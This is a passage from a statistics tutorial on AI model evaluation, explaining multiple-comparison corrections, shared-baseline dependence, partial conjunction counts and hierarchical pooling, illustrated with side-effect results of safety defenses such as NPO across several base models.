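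Suppose an evaluation reports 100 significant changes and 4 of them are false. This is a failure by the family-wise standard because there is at least one error, but a good result by the false discovery standard because only 4% of the findings are wrong. When no real effects exist, the two rates are equal because every finding is false.

The family-wise error rate is suitable when a single false positive would undermine the claim, such as "this defense increases email leakage" in the title of a paper. When the result is a list of suspected side effects for further testing, a few false positives do little harm, so the false discovery rate is more suitable.

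The false discovery rate is an average over the whole list of findings, so it does not apply to a subset chosen later. If 5 of 100 findings are false, all 5 could be among the 10 findings on toxicity, and half the findings in a report on toxicity alone would then be false.

### Four corrections on the same p-values

A hypothetical evaluation of one defended model on ten risk metrics gives these p-values, from smallest to largest: 0.0004, 0.0052, 0.009, 0.012, 0.021, 0.028, 0.041, 0.048, 0.21 and 0.64. Without a correction, eight are significant at the 0.05 level. The number of tests is *m*, here ten.

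**Bonferroni** controls the family-wise error rate in two steps:

1. Divide 0.05 by *m*, which gives 0.005.
2. Declare a result significant if its p-value is at or below that number.

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If at most *m* null hypotheses are true, and each has a 0.05/*m* chance of a false positive, then the chance of any false positive is at most 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent.

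**Holm**, which Sture Holm published in 1979, controls the same error rate but relaxes the threshold as it goes. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of automated code editing, gives the rule:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and the *k*-th with 0.05/(*m* − *k* + 1).
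3. Stop at the first p-value that is above its threshold. Everything before it is significant, and it and everything after it are not.

Holm is safe because it tests the first true null hypothesis it reaches against a threshold at least as strict as the Bonferroni threshold for the true nulls alone. All the other true nulls are still untested at that point, so if there are *m*₀ in total, the threshold is at most 0.05/*m*₀. Holm never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except that it is easier to calculate by hand.

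**Benjamini-Hochberg**, from 1995, controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th with *k* × 0.05/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* that is at or below its threshold. That result and all those before it are significant, even if some of the earlier ones were above their own thresholds.

The method estimates the share of findings that are false positives at each possible cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.028, ten true nulls would produce 10 × 0.028 = 0.28 false positives on average. Six findings pass this cutoff, so the estimated share is 0.28/6, or 4.7%. With a cutoff of 0.041, seven findings pass and the estimated share is 0.41/7, or 5.9%, which is too high.

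**Benjamini-Yekutieli** (2001) follows the same steps as Benjamini-Hochberg but divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.93 for 10 tests and 5.69 for 166. These stricter thresholds control the false discovery rate under any form of dependence, while the standard proofs for Benjamini-Hochberg require independence or a certain kind of positive dependence.

The table gives the threshold for each p-value, with a check mark where the procedure declares the result significant.

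| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.0050 ✓ | 0.0050 ✓ | 0.0050 ✓ | 0.0017 ✓ |
| 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 ✓ | 0.0100 ✓ | 0.0034 |
| 0.009 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 ✓ | 0.0051 |
| 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 ✓ | 0.0068 |
| 0.021 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 ✓ | 0.0085 |
| 0.028 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 ✓ | 0.0102 |
| 0.041 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 |
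| 0.048 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 | 0.0137 |
| 0.21 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 | 0.0154 |
| 0.64 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 |
| **Findings** | **1** | **2** | **6** | **1** |

If the fifth p-value had been 0.026, above its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.025, it would still have counted as significant because the sixth p-value is below its own threshold.

The gap between Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg is also large in practice. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) planted known effects in data for auditing language models and searched for them with several methods. Holm flagged almost the same results as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of what it flagged was real. With valid p-values, Benjamini-Hochberg should keep false findings to about 5% of flagged results on average, so a steep loss of precision may mean that the p-values were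 too small, which no multiple-testing correction can fix.

#### Adjusted p-values

Software usually prints adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare directly with 0.05. For Bonferroni, the adjusted value is the p-value times *m*, with a maximum of 1. For Holm, the multiplier is *m* − *k* + 1, and no adjusted value may be smaller than the one before it. For Benjamini-Hochberg, the formula in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, is

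adjusted p of the *k*-th result = the smallest value of *m* × *p*ⱼ / *j* over all ranks *j* from *k* upward.

In the example, the p-value of 0.0052 becomes 0.052 with Bonferroni, 0.047 with Holm, 0.026 with Benjamini-Hochberg and 0.076 with Benjamini-Yekutieli.

Different results often have the same adjusted p-value because each adjusted value depends on neighboring p-values. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compared the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and applied the Holm correction to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, and all three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

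The other five gaps all had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 × 0.0001. That is probably the smallest p-value his permutation test could produce with about 10,000 random shuffles, multiplied by the 36 tests. An evaluator who corrects permutation tests for multiple comparisons needs enough shuffles for a p-value to remain significant after the correction. With 1,000 shuffles and 166 tests, the smallest possible Bonferroni-adjusted p-value would be 0.166, so no result could be significant.

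Another mistake is to correct p-values twice. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) reports making this error in an earlier version of his analysis, when he applied the Bonferroni correction to p-values that his software had already adjusted by another method.

### Choosing the family

Every correction depends on which tests are included in the family, and in a study like CrossRiskEval this choice makes a large difference. The table shows the absolute value the t-statistic must reach for significance in a paired t-test with five pairs of runs after Bonferroni correction (own calculations).

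| Family | Tests | Threshold for p | *t* needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 1 | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| One defended model, all its non-target metrics | 6 | 0.0083 | 4.9 |
| One risk metric (misuse), all the authors' own models that it applies to | 12 | 0.0042 | 5.9 |
| One defense on three base models | 18 | 0.0028 | 6.6 |
| All the comparisons that the study retained | 166 | 0.0003 | 11.7 |

The right family is the set of tests from which the evaluator would pick findings to support the claim. For a developer deciding whether to apply NPO to one model, it is the six tests on that model. For the claim that no defense in the study raises misuse, it is the 12 misuse tests. For a paper that surveys the whole grid and puts its most striking results in the abstract, it is all 166 tests, because any of them could have appeared there.

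Chandrahas adds that the family should include every comparison the researcher ran, even those left unreported. In his case study, he reports eight gaps between adjacent models in a ranking of nine, but he corrects for 36 comparisons because the ranking implies a comparison between every pair of models.

Researchers who evaluated language models in 2026 have drawn the line in different places:

- *Incoherent Values?* treats all the tests on one model as a family.
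- *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* makes one family for each outcome in its main experiment, across seven models.
- *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of prompts for writing code, puts its 252 main comparisons in one family and gives other scientific questions their own.
- Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, put every test in the paper in one family.

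The last of these evaluates a defense. Mytsyk and his coauthors trained models to be less sycophantic, or less likely to give whatever answer a user seems to want. They applied Benjamini-Hochberg to all 166 of their tests as one family, because the false discovery rate describes the whole set of comparisons in a paper. After correction, 77 results remained significant, which corresponds to a p-value cutoff of about 0.023. On average, fewer than four of the 77 should be false positives.

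Their tests were one-sided and checked only for improvement, so they could not have detected a harmful change. An evaluation of side effects needs two-sided tests or one-sided tests for increased risk.

Benjamini-Hochberg is less sensitive to the size of the family than Bonferroni or Holm. If the invented evaluation had a second set of ten tests with the same p-values, Bonferroni's threshold would fall from 0.005 to 0.0025. Holm would keep only the two results at 0.0004 and lose those at 0.0052. Benjamini-Hochberg would keep 12 of the 20, the same share as before. It becomes stricter only if the additional tests contain fewer real effects.

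#### Fixing the family in advance

Researchers must fix the family of tests before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they can choose a small family to keep a finding or a large one to get rid of it. The second may be more serious in safety work, because a developer who would rather not find a side effect could add dozens of irrelevant metrics until the effect is no longer statistically significant.

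*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) declares two families of comparisons before looking at any p-values, one for the gaps between neighbors in a ranking and one for all pairs of models. Correcting for a large family requires more data. For 40 pairs of models, Bonferroni raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, so an evaluation needs about 2.1 times as many questions to detect the same difference.

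*EnvOS* (2026), an audit of agents that operate computers, uses a separate preregistered analysis for each group of tests and also applies a Holm correction across the whole paper. It labels results that pass their group's analysis but not the paper-wide correction.

The same audit shows that whether a result is significant can depend on unrelated tests. When one condition wins all eight of the cases where two conditions differ, the p-value is 0.0078. The first Holm threshold in the paper-wide family is 0.0042, so this result fails if it has the smallest p-value in the family. But if six other tests have already passed, two such results have an adjusted p-value of 0.047 and are significant.

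### Tests that share a baseline

The controlled part of CrossRiskEval makes 108 comparisons against 27 baseline measurements (three base models times nine metrics), by our count. Each baseline is used in four comparisons, because each metric is a non-target risk for four defenses. If a baseline happens to be too high, all four changes calculated from it will be too low.

Let *b* be the measured baseline and *d*₁ and *d*₂ the scores of two defended models, with independent errors. The two changes are *d*₁ − *b* and *d*₂ − *b*. Their covariance is the variance of *b*, because that is all they have in common. Their correlation, if the two defended scores are equally variable, is

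Var(*b*) / [Var(*b*) + Var(*d*)],

which is 0.5 when all the scores have the same variance.

On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for example, NPO raised the misuse score by 13.1 percentage points, while RMU, Unbias and Task Vector lowered it by 3.1, 2.2 and 1.1 points. Meng, Cong and colleagues label the last three as Synergies. All three decreases are measured from the same baseline, which has a standard error of about 0.4 points over five runs. If the measured baseline was two standard errors too high, the decreases would really be about 2.4, 1.5 and 0.4 points. Together they are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each had been measured from a separate baseline.

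#### Dunnett's test

Charles Dunnett published a test for this situation in 1955, for experiments that compare several treatments with one control group. It controls the family-wise error rate and takes the shared control into account:

1. Estimate one standard deviation, *s*, from the variation within every group, including the control.
2. For each treatment, calculate *t* = (treatment average − control average) / [*s* × √(1/*n*_treatment + 1/*n*_control)], where the two *n* are the numbers of runs.
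3. Compare every *t* with one critical value. It comes from the distribution of the largest *t* among all the treatments when none has an effect, given the correlation from the shared control.

With four defenses and five runs of each model, the critical value is about 2.65. The Bonferroni value is higher, about 2.74, because it doesn't use the correlation. The table shows the test results for the four misuse changes, along with an ordinary unpaired *t*, which uses only the variation of the two models in each comparison (own calculations).

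| Defense | Change in misuse (points) | Unpaired *t* | Dunnett's *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | +13.1 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| RMU | −3.1 | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| Unbias | −2.2 | −4.9 | −2.9 |
| Task Vector | −1.1 | −2.1 | −1.4 |

Three of the changes pass Dunnett's test, but Task Vector's decrease does not. This result is only approximate, because the test assumes that all the models vary equally from run to run. The model defended with NPO varies almost three times as much as the base model, which inflates the common standard deviation. Task Vector's decrease would still fail if the evaluator left NPO out.

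An evaluator can also reduce the problem by running the base model more often. If every model's results are equally variable, it is most efficient to run the base model √*k* times as often as each of the *k* defended models, or twice as often for four defenses.

#### Dependence through shared prompts

Tests also depend on each other when all the models answer the same prompts. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns that common corrections such as Bonferroni can be too conservative for small AI evaluations, where comparisons share items and are strongly dependent. Bonferroni remains valid in that case, but it misses more real effects than necessary.

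With a few hundred prompts or more, the bootstrap can find a less strict threshold from the data:

1. Resample the prompts as in the earlier bootstrap, but for all the models at once.
2. For each comparison, calculate how far the change in the new sample is from the original change, in standard errors.
3. Record the largest of these distances in the family.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The value that 95% of the recorded distances stay below is the threshold for every comparison.

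If the comparisons are correlated, the largest distance is usually not much greater than a typical one, and the threshold is lower than Bonferroni's. A version by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf removes the comparisons that pass the threshold and repeats the procedure on the rest, much as Holm's method improves on Bonferroni's.

Mytsyk and his coauthors argue that Benjamini-Hochberg is appropriate for controlling the false discovery rate because tests with the same questions and the same base model are probably positively dependent. This is reasonable for their one-sided tests, but the proof for positively dependent tests does not cover every set of two-sided tests. An evaluator who needs a guarantee can use Benjamini-Yekutieli, but it can leave far fewer findings. In the example with ten p-values, it reduces six findings to one.

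### Comparing every model with every other

A developer choosing among several defenses may want to compare the defended models with each other as well as with the base model. The number of possible pairs grows from six with four models to 15 with six.

Mandujano Reyes simulated four models that answered the same 400 questions and had the same true ability. He repeated the experiment 2,000 times and counted how often each method found at least one difference.

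| Method | Family-wise error rate |
|---|---|
| Six tests without correction | 0.192 |
| Six tests with Bonferroni | 0.042 |
| One omnibus test | 0.052 |

The uncorrected rate is lower than the 0.26 expected from six independent tests, because the pairs share models and their false positives tend to occur together. It is still almost four times the intended 0.05. Both alternatives have rates close to 0.05.

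An omnibus test checks only whether all the models could have the same true average. The version used here, a repeated-measures analysis of variance, first removes the differences in difficulty between questions. It then divides the variation between the models' averages by the variation that remains. This ratio, called F, should be close to 1 if the models are equally good.

He then applied the methods to six real models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models' accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Without a correction, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly, and 3 remained significant after either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction. By my calculation from the p-values he reports, Benjamini-Hochberg would have kept all 5.

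One of the three surviving differences, between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, was not significant in a second analysis that modeled the questions and subjects as random effects. That analysis gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Both methods are reasonable, so it matters little which side of the threshold this difference fell on.

The omnibus test gave F = 4.45 and p = 0.0005. When Mandujano Reyes ignored that the models had answered the same questions, F fell to 2.90 and p rose to 0.013. The test is a good first step when comparing several models, but a significant result does not show which of them differ, so he recommends testing the pairs next, with a correction. If the only question is whether each defense changed its base model, Dunnett's test is more direct and does not test the other pairs.

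### What correction does to CrossRiskEval

Meng, Cong and colleagues made 166 comparisons at a threshold of 0.05, without a correction, and found 128 significant changes. If none of the defenses had side effects, about 8 comparisons would have been significant by chance, so chance alone cannot explain a total of 128.

The non-significant results allow an estimate of how many of the 128 are false (own calculation):

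1. A valid test of a true null hypothesis is non-significant 95% of the time.
2. If all 38 non-significant results come from true nulls, there are about 38/0.95 = 40 true nulls.
3. About 5% of those 40, or 2, would be significant by chance.

About 2 of the 128 findings, or 1.6%, would be false. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the 38 are likely to be real changes that the test missed. In 40 independent tests where the null hypothesis is true, more than five false positives would occur only about 1.4% of the time, although shared baselines make such a cluster more likely.

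Including the 26 comparisons that the authors excluded for low baselines would hardly change this. The authors excluded them partly because the changes were small, so the exclusion depended on the results. If all 26 were non-significant, 64 of the 192 comparisons would be non-significant, and there would be about 67 true nulls, 3 of which would be false positives.

These corrections assume that the p-values are valid, which is doubtful for privacy leakage and for toxicity in the released models. A correction also does not change what a test measures. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about its own corrected results, which rest on one answer per question and so reflect differences between questions rather than randomness in the model. CrossRiskEval's tests reflect randomness in text generation rather than differences between prompts, so a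 result that passed even the strictest correction would show only that the change is larger than that randomness on the prompts tested.

#### Individual findings

A claim about one particular side effect needs more scrutiny. The paper reports no p-values, so readers can't apply Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg exactly, but they can calculate the thresholds. For all 128 findings to pass Benjamini-Hochberg, the largest of their p-values must be at most 128 × 0.05/166 = 0.039. With five pairs, that raises the required *t* from 2.8 to about 3.0, so most of the findings would probably remain significant. Benjamini-Yekutieli would require a *t* of at least 5.1.

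A Bonferroni correction over 166 tests requires a *t* of 11.7 in magnitude. The paired *t* values are unknown, but the unpaired ones are a rough guide, since the two should be similar if the matched runs are uncorrelated. NPO's increase in misuse on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has an unpaired *t* of 12.6 and would pass unless the correlation between matched runs was below about −0.25. Unbias's decrease on the same metric has an unpaired *t* of −4.9 and would fail. That value is almost exactly at the threshold for six tests, so whether the decrease counts as a finding depends on which tests are corrected together.

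The same rough check on all the significant changes in the authors' own models gives the following (own calculations).

| Metrics | Significant in the study | Unpaired *t* above 11.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 32 | 13 |
| Fairness | 21 | 18 |
| Safety | 26 | 2 |
| All | 79 | 33 |

The difference between the categories comes mainly from how much the scores vary between runs. Fairness scores barely vary, so even a change of one percentage point can pass. The two safety changes that pass are large increases in misuse, one with NPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the other with Task Vector on Gemma-2-2B-it (from 19.0% to 29.7%). A very large *t* is therefore not a reliable sign that a side effect is among the most important.

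The threshold of 11.7 is so high because there are only five pairs of runs. With ten pairs, the same correction would require a *t* of about 5.7. An unpaired test of the ten scores from the existing five pairs, if planned in advance, would require about 6.1. A sign-flip test can't reach a p-value of 0.05 with five pairs, and would need 13 pairs to reach 0.0003. In a study with many comparisons, adding a few seeds can matter more than the choice of correction.

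### The case against adjusting

Some statisticians and epidemiologists reject these corrections altogether. The best-known argument is by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). He objects to the premise that chance might explain every association in the data. He argues that empirical research assumes nature follows regular laws, so researchers should not start by supposing that all their observations are random noise. He also points out that reducing false positives this way means missing more real effects. He would rather report each result uncorrected and let later studies eliminate the false leads.

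Part of this argument fits model defenses well. A defense changes the model's parameters, so it is hard to believe that any risk score stays exactly the same. It is not credible that all 166 true changes are zero, and CrossRiskEval's results contradict this. The more realistic error is to get the direction of a change wrong, or to treat a trivial change as important.

It also seems odd that the evidence for one side effect depends on how many others the evaluator tested. NPO's effect on misuse is the same whether the study has six comparisons or 166. The eight cases in *EnvOS* are another example.

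The usual reply is that readers rarely see results one at a time. When someone searches 166 comparisons and reports the largest changes, those changes are large partly by chance, and their sizes tend to be exaggerated. A single p-value does not account for the search. Relying on later studies to catch false leads also works only if someone runs those studies, and few people re-evaluate a model once a newer one has replaced it.

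Defenders of correction can also point out that it doesn't have to assume every effect is zero. Holm's method limits the family-wise error rate no matter how many effects are real, and the false discovery rate explicitly allows for many real effects. Sander Greenland and James Robins replied to Rothman in *Empirical-Bayes Adjustments for Multiple Comparisons Are Sometimes Useful* (1991). They favored moving the estimates toward each other instead of raising the threshold for significance, an approach related to the partial pooling in the next section.

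The right balance between avoiding false alarms and avoiding missed effects depends on how much harm each error does. If a false alarm leads only to another test, while a missed increase puts a harmful model into use, a strict family-wise correction is the wrong tool for screening. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought* notes that a correction makes it harder to declare an effect but does not establish that the effect is zero. A developer who reports "no significant side effects after Bonferroni correction" may simply have run many tests with few seeds. But a researcher who publishes a ranking of defenses, or warns users against one of them, should be able to show that the result is not just a chance finding among many tests.

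An evaluator can satisfy both concerns by testing in two stages. The first stage screens the whole grid with Benjamini-Hochberg, or without any correction, and reports every estimate with its interval, its raw and adjusted p-values and the size of the family. The second stage remeasures only the most important changes, using new runs of both models and preferably new prompts. If ten changes go forward, Bonferroni corrects for only ten tests, and with ten new pairs of runs the required *t* is about 3.7 instead of 11.7. The new runs also give a fresh baseline and estimates that are not exaggerated by the original selection.

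## Summarizing results across models and defenses

CrossRiskEval has 192 comparisons, too many for a reader to consider one by one, so it needs a summary. The summary might state how many comparisons show an effect, how large the effect is on average, or how much it varies between models. Each of these needs its own method, and a correct average can still be misleading if the effect varies a lot.

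### In how many comparisons is there an effect?

The usual answer is the number of significant results. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, criticize this habit among researchers who test two language programs on many datasets and count the datasets where p is below 0.05. Nothing limits how far such a count can exceed the true number. They simulated 100 independent tests with no real effects, repeated this 1,000 times, and found that the count was too high in 96.3% of the repetitions. (The theoretical chance of at least one false positive is 99.4%, and the chance of two or more is 96.3%, so the simulation may have overlooked cases with exactly one. This is an own calculation.)

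They recommend a method by Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller that produces a count with a guarantee. It tests the claim that at least *u* of *N* effects are real, for *u* = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. Sort the *N* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Set aside the *u* − 1 smallest, since all of them could belong to real effects.
3. Test whether the other *N* − *u* + 1 p-values could all come from true null hypotheses. If they could not, at least *u* effects are real.
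4. Report the largest *u* for which this test and all the earlier ones give a p-value of at most 0.05.

The probability that the reported count exceeds the true number of effects is then at most 5%. The null hypothesis in step 3, that fewer than *u* effects are real, is called a partial conjunction null. Its p-value has two common forms. The Bonferroni form uses only the smallest of the remaining p-values:

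*p* = (*N* − *u* + 1) × *p*₍ᵤ₎,

where *p*₍ᵤ₎ is the *u*-th smallest p-value. The Fisher form uses all of the remaining ones:

*p* = probability that χ² ≥ −2 × [ln *p*₍ᵤ₎ + … + ln *p*₍ₙ₎],

where *p*₍ₙ₎ is the largest p-value and χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with 2(*N* − *u* + 1) degrees of freedom. It works because −2 ln *p* follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom when the null hypothesis is true, and independent chi-squared values add up to another chi-squared value.

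One of the paper's examples compares Mate and Redshift, two programs that analyze sentence grammar, on seven genres of English text. The table shows the results of applying both forms to the seven published p-values (own calculations).

| *u* | *u*-th smallest p-value | Bonferroni form | Fisher form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0046 | 0.032 ✓ | 0.0003 ✓ |
| 2 | 0.0376 | 0.23 | 0.004 ✓ |
| 3 | 0.0823 | 0.41 | 0.012 ✓ |
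| 4 | 0.0912 | 0.36 | 0.024 ✓ |
| 5 | 0.0969 | 0.29 | 0.045 ✓ |
| 6 | 0.0979 | 0.20 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 0.1662 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Two genres are individually significant. The Bonferroni form supports one real difference, but the Fisher form supports five. If only four differences were real, the three largest p-values would come from true nulls, and three such p-values would together be this small only 4.5% of the time.

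The Fisher form does not identify the five genres. The Bonferroni form can identify individual genres because it follows the same rule as Holm's correction, but here it identifies only news magazines. The Fisher form also requires independent tests. When Dror and colleagues repeated their simulation with some correlated tests, the Fisher form detected nonexistent effects 23.4% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the Bonferroni form.

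Their results on real data were as follows.

| Comparison | Datasets | Significant at 0.05 | Bonferroni count | Fisher count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, Mate and SpaCy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Grammar, Mate and Redshift | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Parts of speech, MIMICK and a rival | 23 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 12, overlapping | 10 | 6 | 10 (not valid) |
| Word similarity | 12, overlapping | 8 | 6 | 7 (not valid) |

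The ordinary count can therefore be too cautious when many independent effects are small, as well as too optimistic when datasets overlap.

The parts-of-speech example also contains a mistake that is relevant to measuring side effects. The paper names six languages in which MIMICK outperforms its rival, but according to the paper's own accuracy figures, MIMICK does worse in three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The p-values came from two-sided tests, so the count of 16 includes losses. To count how many risks rose, an evaluator should use one-sided p-values for increases, and count decreases separately.

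In CrossRiskEval, several comparisons use the same baseline, so the Bonferroni form is safer. Meng, Cong and colleagues don't publish p-values, but in the rough check in the previous section, 33 of the 79 significant changes in their own models passed a Bonferroni threshold for 166 tests. With only five runs per model, the true number of effects is probably much higher.

The number of significant results also grows with the number of runs, so their share is a poor measure of how much a defense changes other risks. Evaluators need to estimate the size of the changes as well.

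### Estimating the average and the variation together

Suppose an evaluator measures one defense on several base models with one risk metric. Let *yⱼ* be the log ratio (the logarithm of the defended score divided by the baseline) on base model *j*. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, divides it into three parts:

*yⱼ* = *μ* + *bⱼ* + *eⱼ*.

Here *μ* is the average effect of the defense over base models of this kind, and *bⱼ* is the difference between the true effect on model *j* and that average. The *bⱼ* are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *φ*, which measures how much the effect varies between base models. The last term, *eⱼ*, is measurement error, and the evaluator estimates its standard error *sⱼ* from the runs or prompts.

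The true effect on model *j* is *μ* + *bⱼ*. One could estimate it from model *j* alone, or assume that the defense has the same effect everywhere and use the average. Partial pooling is a compromise:

estimate for model *j* = *wⱼ* × *yⱼ* + (1 − *wⱼ*) × *μ*, with *wⱼ* = *φ*² / (*φ*² + *sⱼ*²).

A precise measurement has a weight *w* near 1 and hardly moves. As the noise increases, *w* falls toward 0, until the measurement moves most of the way to the average. The table shows four invented base models, with *φ* set to 0.10. The average *μ* is 0.205, with each measurement counted in proportion to 1/(*φ*² + *sⱼ*²).

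| Base model | Measured log ratio | Standard error | Weight *w* | Pooled log ratio | Change in risk, measured → pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.12 | +11% → +13% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.20 | +22% → +22% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +35% → +29% |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.24 | +82% → +28% |

Model D has by far the worst raw side effect, but its measurement is also much less certain than the others. After pooling, its estimate is slightly below model C's. Ranking the models by raw values would have singled out D mainly because of noise.

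#### Does pooling replace corrections for many tests?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a hierarchical model usually makes a multiple-comparisons correction unnecessary. They are less concerned about false positives than about getting the sign of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size. A correction such as Bonferroni widens the interval around each estimate without changing the estimate, whereas a hierarchical model pulls the estimates toward each other, especially the extreme ones.

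Their algebra shows why this leads to fewer false claims. Suppose two base models have the same standard error *s*. Pooling multiplies the difference between their estimates by *w*, but it multiplies the standard error of that difference only by √*w*. The number of standard errors between them therefore falls by a factor of

√*w* = 1 / √(1 + *s*²/*φ*²).

If the measurement error is as large as the true variation between models, the factor is 0.71, and a difference of 2.5 standard errors becomes 1.8. If the true variation is much larger than the error, the factor is close to 1 and the difference barely changes. This adjustment depends on how much the effects seem to vary, while Bonferroni's depends only on the number of tests.

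They tested the idea with simulations based on a study of coaching for a college admission test in eight schools. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew eight true effects, added errors as large as those in the real study, and compared all 28 pairs of schools.

| Standard deviation of the true effects | Method | Pairs significant | Of these, correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate estimates, uncorrected | 7% | 63% |
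| 5 points | Hierarchical model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate estimates, uncorrected | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Hierarchical model | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller effects, the separate estimates produced at least one significant pair in 47% of the repetitions, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. But in the same paper's comparison of average mathematics scores between US states, where the true differences are large, the hierarchical model found more clear differences than a correction for the false discovery rate did.

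The simulations are close to a best case for the method, because the true effects came from the normal distribution that the statistical model assumes. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "puts more of a burden on the model". They also compare schools with each other, while a defense evaluation usually compares each model with zero. Pooling moves estimates toward the average effect, which may be far from zero. If *μ* is 0.20 and *φ* is 0.10, a measured log ratio of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.20 becomes +0.14. The apparent decrease in risk becomes an increase because the other base models showed an increase. This is sensible if the models respond alike, but it could hide a model that really does respond differently.

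#### The problem with three base models

The method needs an estimate of *φ*, but Meng, Cong and colleagues applied each of their defenses to only three base models. Even with no measurement error, a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it (own calculation). With an interval this wide, the right amount of pooling could be anywhere from strong to almost none.

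A Bayesian analysis can add a prior for *φ*, but with three values the choice of prior largely determines the answer. Another option is to assume that *φ* is the same for all four defenses that share a non-target metric. This would narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 1.9 times the estimate if the results for the four defenses were independent. But a shared *φ* is hard to justify if one defense retrains the whole model and another edits a small part of it. Adding base models would help more than either option.

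If *sⱼ* is too small, the model treats noise as real variation and pools too little. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) reports that repeated runs of language models often vary more than simple yes-or-no sampling predicts, especially when the models act as agents. The paper adds a parameter for the extra variation, which makes its statistical model fit the results of a mathematics test and an agent benchmark much better.

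#### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Two government bodies now promote these methods. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a framework for hierarchical Bayesian models, designed for evaluations with nested data and costly test runs. It covers both question-and-answer benchmarks and agentic evaluations. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows how a statistical model of benchmark results can divide the variance among its sources and estimate the difficulty of each question.

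*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares hierarchical models with simpler methods. Methods that ignored the grouping in the data gave biased estimates, which can make two AI models seem significantly different when they are not. A bootstrap over groups accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount and type of data. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to such changes in the data. Hierarchical models are still rarely used in AI evaluation, according to the paper.

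Arawjo considers Bayesian inference more principled for small studies, but his statistical software for evaluators is still frequentist, and he leaves a Bayesian version for future work.

### Reversals across base models

An average across models can hide differences in the direction of an effect. DPO changed privacy agreement by +28.3%, −8.9% and −3.3% on the three base models. Averaging the log ratios gives an increase of 4.2%, which describes none of the three models. If the three are treated as a sample of base models, the 95% confidence interval for this average runs from −34% to +64% (own calculations).

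Partial pooling would hardly change these estimates. The three log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.18, and their largest standard error over the five runs is about 0.025, so every weight *w* is at least 0.98. Randomness in text generation therefore cannot explain the reversal, but chance differences between training runs might, because *bⱼ* also includes that variation.

NPO's effect on misuse is an even clearer case:

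| Base model | Misuse, base → defended | RCR | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.3712 → 0.5020 | +35.2% | +0.302 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.4675 → 0.4094 | −12.4% | −0.133 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 0.1898 → 0.1603 | −15.5% | −0.169 |
| Average | | +2.4% | 0.000 |

The average log ratio is zero to three decimal places, although the study labels all three changes significant. NPO made one model much more compliant with harmful instructions, and a summary that reported only the average would hide this.

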